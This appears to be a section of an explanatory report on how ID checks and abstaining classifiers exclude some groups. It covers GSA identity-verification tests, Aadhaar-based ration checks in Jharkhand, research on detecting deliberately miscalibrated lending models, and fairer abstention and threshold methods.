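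The study probably understates the failure rates because it left out people who gave up before finishing all five products, and they may have had more trouble with the technology. It also did not measure how many fraudulent applicants each product let in, so Marmot's low rate could in principle come from a more lenient check. The analysis did not separate the causes of failure either, so a vendor cannot tell whether Dingo's higher rates for Black users came from its camera software, its check for a live face or its face comparison, each of which would need a different repair.

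GSA called the results preliminary and planned to publish a final report in 2025 with statistics for every step of the process, according to Nextgov/FCW's *GSA testing finds variations in the accuracy of digital ID verification tech* (2024).

### Missed food rations in Jharkhand

Hanaoka and colleagues use the word "inconvenience" for the share of adults whom an age check sends to a second step. The word is fair when someone wants to open a website, but wrong when someone must pass the check to collect food.

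India's Public Distribution System provides subsidised grain to about 800 million people through local dealers. Some of the grain never reaches the intended recipients, a loss known as leakage. The state of Jharkhand tried to reduce leakage by requiring dealers to check each recipient's biometrics against Aadhaar, the national identity system, before handing over a ration. *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2020) reports a randomised trial of this requirement, in which some areas introduced the check earlier than others.

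Drèze, Khera and Somanchi summarise and criticise the findings in *Balancing corruption and exclusion*. The check alone did not reduce leakage, which was about 20% in the areas without it. It made collecting rations more costly for cardholders and caused some people to lose benefits, especially in vulnerable groups. The three critics had reached the same conclusion in a 2017 survey of 890 households, where they found that widows, the elderly and manual workers were affected most.

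A biometric check can stop one person from collecting another's ration, but it does not measure how much grain the dealer hands over. In Jharkhand, where at most 3% of ration cards were fake, identity fraud was a smaller problem than dealers giving people less grain than they were owed or recording handovers that had never happened.

In July 2017, the state also began using the digital records to decide how much grain to send each dealer. If the records showed that a dealer had not handed out 20 kg, the state sent 20 kg less the next month. This policy, called reconciliation, included grain left over from earlier months. By the end of June, the average dealer in the areas with the check had more than 7,700 kg of undistributed grain on record, about a month's supply. Many dealers had already disposed of it, so when the state sent less, they had less to hand out.

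Over the following four months, cardholders bore 49% of the reduction in supplies. In July alone, an additional 1.6 million people in these areas, 13% of all beneficiaries, received nothing. The state withdrew the policy within four months but tried again in August 2018.

Reconciliation also changed what happened to a person whose fingerprint failed. Drèze and colleagues give the example of a widow with worn fingerprints. Previously, the dealer could give her rice anyway without losing anything, and this discretion served as an informal fallback. Under reconciliation, the state would treat that rice as undistributed and deduct it from the dealer's next delivery.

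Researchers disagree about whether this harm came with any reduction in corruption. Muralidharan and colleagues argue that biometric checks combined with reconciliation did reduce leakage, but with greater harm to beneficiaries. Drèze and colleagues answer that the state introduced reconciliation everywhere at once, so the evidence comes from comparing the months before and after, not from the randomised part of the study. They also regard the reduction as a temporary recovery of grain that had leaked earlier. In a reply, also called *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar defend their method. Both sides agree on the trial's result for the check alone, which is also better supported.

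Biometric checks do not always have this effect. *Building State Capacity* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2016) reports an earlier randomised trial covering 19 million people in 157 subdistricts of Andhra Pradesh, where the state introduced biometric smartcards for public-works wages and pensions. Leakage fell, and beneficiaries preferred the new system.

The same identity system can also exclude people who have not failed a fingerprint check. In 2017, Jharkhand cancelled large numbers of ration cards that were not linked to Aadhaar and described them as fake. The trial's survey showed that most of the cancelled cards belonged to real households, which tended to be poorer, less educated and of lower caste. An 11-year-old girl from one such household died that September after prolonged hunger.

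These differences affect the cost of abstaining in Chow's rule. Suppose a failed check does 1 unit of harm to 95% of users, who can easily come back, and 100 units to the other 5%, who go without food. If both groups fail equally often, the average harm per failure is about 6. If the vulnerable 5% account for half of all failures, as they might if worn fingerprints are more common among poor people, the average is about 50. A designer who asked typical users would estimate the cost at 1.

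### Lowering confidence on purpose

The systems described so far treat groups unequally by accident, but an operator can also use abstention to exclude people deliberately. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical lender that wants to avoid some group of applicants. Because denying them openly could attract a regulator's attention, the lender makes its model uncertain about them and sends them to a slow review with burdensome requirements. Many give up, and the lender's records show caution and few denials.

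To show that this is possible, the researchers retrained models with two different goals. Outside the targeted group, the model learns in the usual way. Inside it, the model learns to spread its probabilities almost evenly but to leave the correct class slightly ahead. If there are *C* classes, the target probabilities are

- ε + (1 − ε)/*C* for the correct class
- (1 − ε)/*C* for each of the others.

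With two classes and ε = 0.2, the targets are 60% and 40%. If the model learned these targets exactly, a lender that abstains below 80% confidence would abstain on everyone in the group. The right answer would still get the higher probability, so an audit that checks only accuracy would miss the problem.

One test used loan records and targeted people under 35 with a credit score below 600 who wanted a loan for home improvements, about 2% of the data. The manipulation hardly changed the model's accuracy, either overall (91.7% before and 91.8% after) or on the targeted applicants.

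The manipulation damages calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy. Suppose an auditor runs the model on 1,000 people whose outcomes are known, and the model's confidence is about 60% for 40 of them. A calibrated model would classify 24 of those 40 correctly. If this one classifies 37 correctly, its confidence for that group is 32.5 percentage points too low. Averaged over all 1,000 people, the gap is only 1.3 points, so the auditor should check each range of confidence separately. In the loan test, the gap in the targeted range was 11 points, while the average over everyone rose from 0.9 to 2.9 points.

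A dishonest lender could still invent the confidence scores it gives the auditor, and an honest one may not want to hand over its model. *Confidential Guardian* addresses both problems with zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method for proving a statement without revealing the information behind it. The audit works as follows:

1. The lender commits to one model cryptographically, so that it cannot swap the model later in the audit.
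2. The auditor supplies reference cases with known outcomes.
3. The lender runs the model on them and proves that the scores really came from the committed model.
4. The lender proves that the gap between confidence and accuracy is below a public limit in every range. The auditor learns whether the model passed, but nothing else about it.

The proofs are practical for small models. On a laptop, each case took 0.42 seconds for the loan model, so 1,000 cases would take 7 minutes. For a network that judged age from face pictures, each picture would take an estimated 333 seconds and 1.27 gigabytes of data, so 1,000 pictures would take almost four days.

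The audit also makes several assumptions. The reference cases must include enough people from the targeted group, or the gap will not show. This is hard to ensure if the auditor doesn't know whom the lender wants to avoid. The model should have been well calibrated before any manipulation, because a careless developer can produce the same gap as a dishonest one. Rabanser and colleagues therefore treat a failed audit as a reason to investigate, not as proof of intent. The lender must also use the audited model for its real customers.

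A lender could pass a calibration audit and still discriminate. It could collect less information about one group, which would make its model less confident about them but still well calibrated. It could also apply a stricter abstention threshold to that group, or leave the model alone and review the group's cases more slowly. An auditor should therefore compare abstention rates, waiting times and final outcomes between groups, as well as calibration.

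### Making refusals more equal

Jones and colleagues suggest fixing the classifier before adding a reject option. They tested group distributionally robust optimisation, a training method that minimises the loss of whichever group currently has the highest loss, instead of the average loss. The resulting models had much more similar accuracies across groups. When the models abstained more, accuracy for the worst-served group consistently improved, although small gaps remained on two of the five datasets. Developers need to know which group each training example belongs to, but they don't need to know the groups of the finished model's users.

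Another approach, proposed in *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues, 2025), is to abstain on confident predictions that look unfair as well as on doubtful ones. The system first searches for patterns, such as a model predicting low incomes for Black women in management much more often than for other managers of the same age. It then compares each person who fits a pattern with the ten most similar people in a favoured group, here white men, and the ten most similar people outside it. If the share with a high income differs by more than 30 percentage points between these two sets of ten, the system flags the prediction as unfair.

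The method was tested on census data, with models that predicted whether a person had a high income and abstained on about 20% of cases. These are the results for one type of model. A false negative means predicting a low income for someone with a high one.

| | Accuracy on decided cases | Largest gap in false negative rates between groups |
|---|---|---|
| No abstention | 78% | Below 40 points |
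| Abstaining on doubtful cases | 83% | 40 points |
| Abstaining on doubtful and unfair cases | 80% | 20 points |

Ordinary abstention lowered the false negative rate for white men and raised it for other groups. The new method halved the gap but lowered accuracy by 3 points. On data about repeat offending, it did not reduce accuracy compared with ordinary abstention, but it improved fairness less.

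The method relies on human reviewers to settle the flagged cases and gives them an explanation. Lenders and colleagues describe two Black women in management with predicted low incomes. Many of the white men most similar to the first woman worked longer hours and had more education, so a reviewer might keep her prediction. Those most similar to the second woman had similar hours and education to hers, so a reviewer might overturn her prediction. The researchers did not test whether reviewers make fairer decisions. The figures above leave out everyone the system abstained on, so they could improve while members of the disadvantaged group wait longer for an answer.

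If the system has more flagged cases than it may abstain on, it automatically reverses the less confident predictions. Two people who differ only in race or sex could then receive different decisions because of that difference, which would be hard to defend in many settings.

Separate thresholds for each group look simpler but cannot usually make both error rates equal. Suppose a face recognition system has these error rates:

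| Threshold | FMR, group A | FMR, group B | FNMR, both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 2% |
| 70 | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 5% |

Thresholds of 60 for group A and 70 for group B would give both groups a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, but the system would fail to match 5% of genuine users in group B and 2% in group A. The system would also need to know each user's group. If users declared it themselves, an impostor could choose the group with the lower threshold.

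NIST's login rules require a single fixed threshold and describe varying it by group as not feasible. Since every group must meet the limit on false matches, the system in the example would have to use a threshold of 70 for everyone. Temoshok and colleagues write that the groups must include those defined by sex and skin tone when these affect performance. A single strict threshold protects group B from impostors but causes more false non-matches in both groups.

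The recommended limit of 5% on false non-matches does not explicitly apply to each group. If a system fails to match 20% of a group that makes up a tenth of users, and 3% of everyone else, its overall rate is 4.7%, which is within the limit. An agency that wants to protect such a group needs to set its own limit for that group.

No classifier works for everyone, so the fallback often matters most. Suppose a check fails 2% of group A and 10% of group B, and that 5% of the people who fail in group A and 30% of those who fail in group B cannot complete the fallback. The system excludes 0.1% of group A and 3% of group B. Members of group B fail the check 5 times as often as members of group A, but are excluded 30 times as often. Halving group B's failures at the check would reduce its exclusion rate to 1.5%, while a fallback that worked as well for group B as for group A would reduce it to 0.5%.

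Besides a non-biometric way to log in, NIST's guidelines emphasise alternatives to face recognition when a service first establishes who a user is, according to Biometric Update's *NIST finalizes first full Digital Identity Guidelines update since 2017*. A July 2026 implementation guide covers formal redress procedures for users, according to Biometric Update's *ATARC publishes implementation guide for NIST SP 800-63-4*. If these procedures are quick enough, they could help people failed by both the check and the fallback.

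Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar have studied biometric checks in Indian welfare programmes for more than a decade. Their first recommendation is safeguards against exclusion, including an offline fallback. They also advise governments to use the technology to improve beneficiaries' experience before trying to save money. In a ration shop, the fallback might be a paper record or a one-time code, but the dealer must not lose grain by using it. A dishonest dealer could invent fallback transactions, so the state would need to ask a sample of cardholders whether they had received their food.
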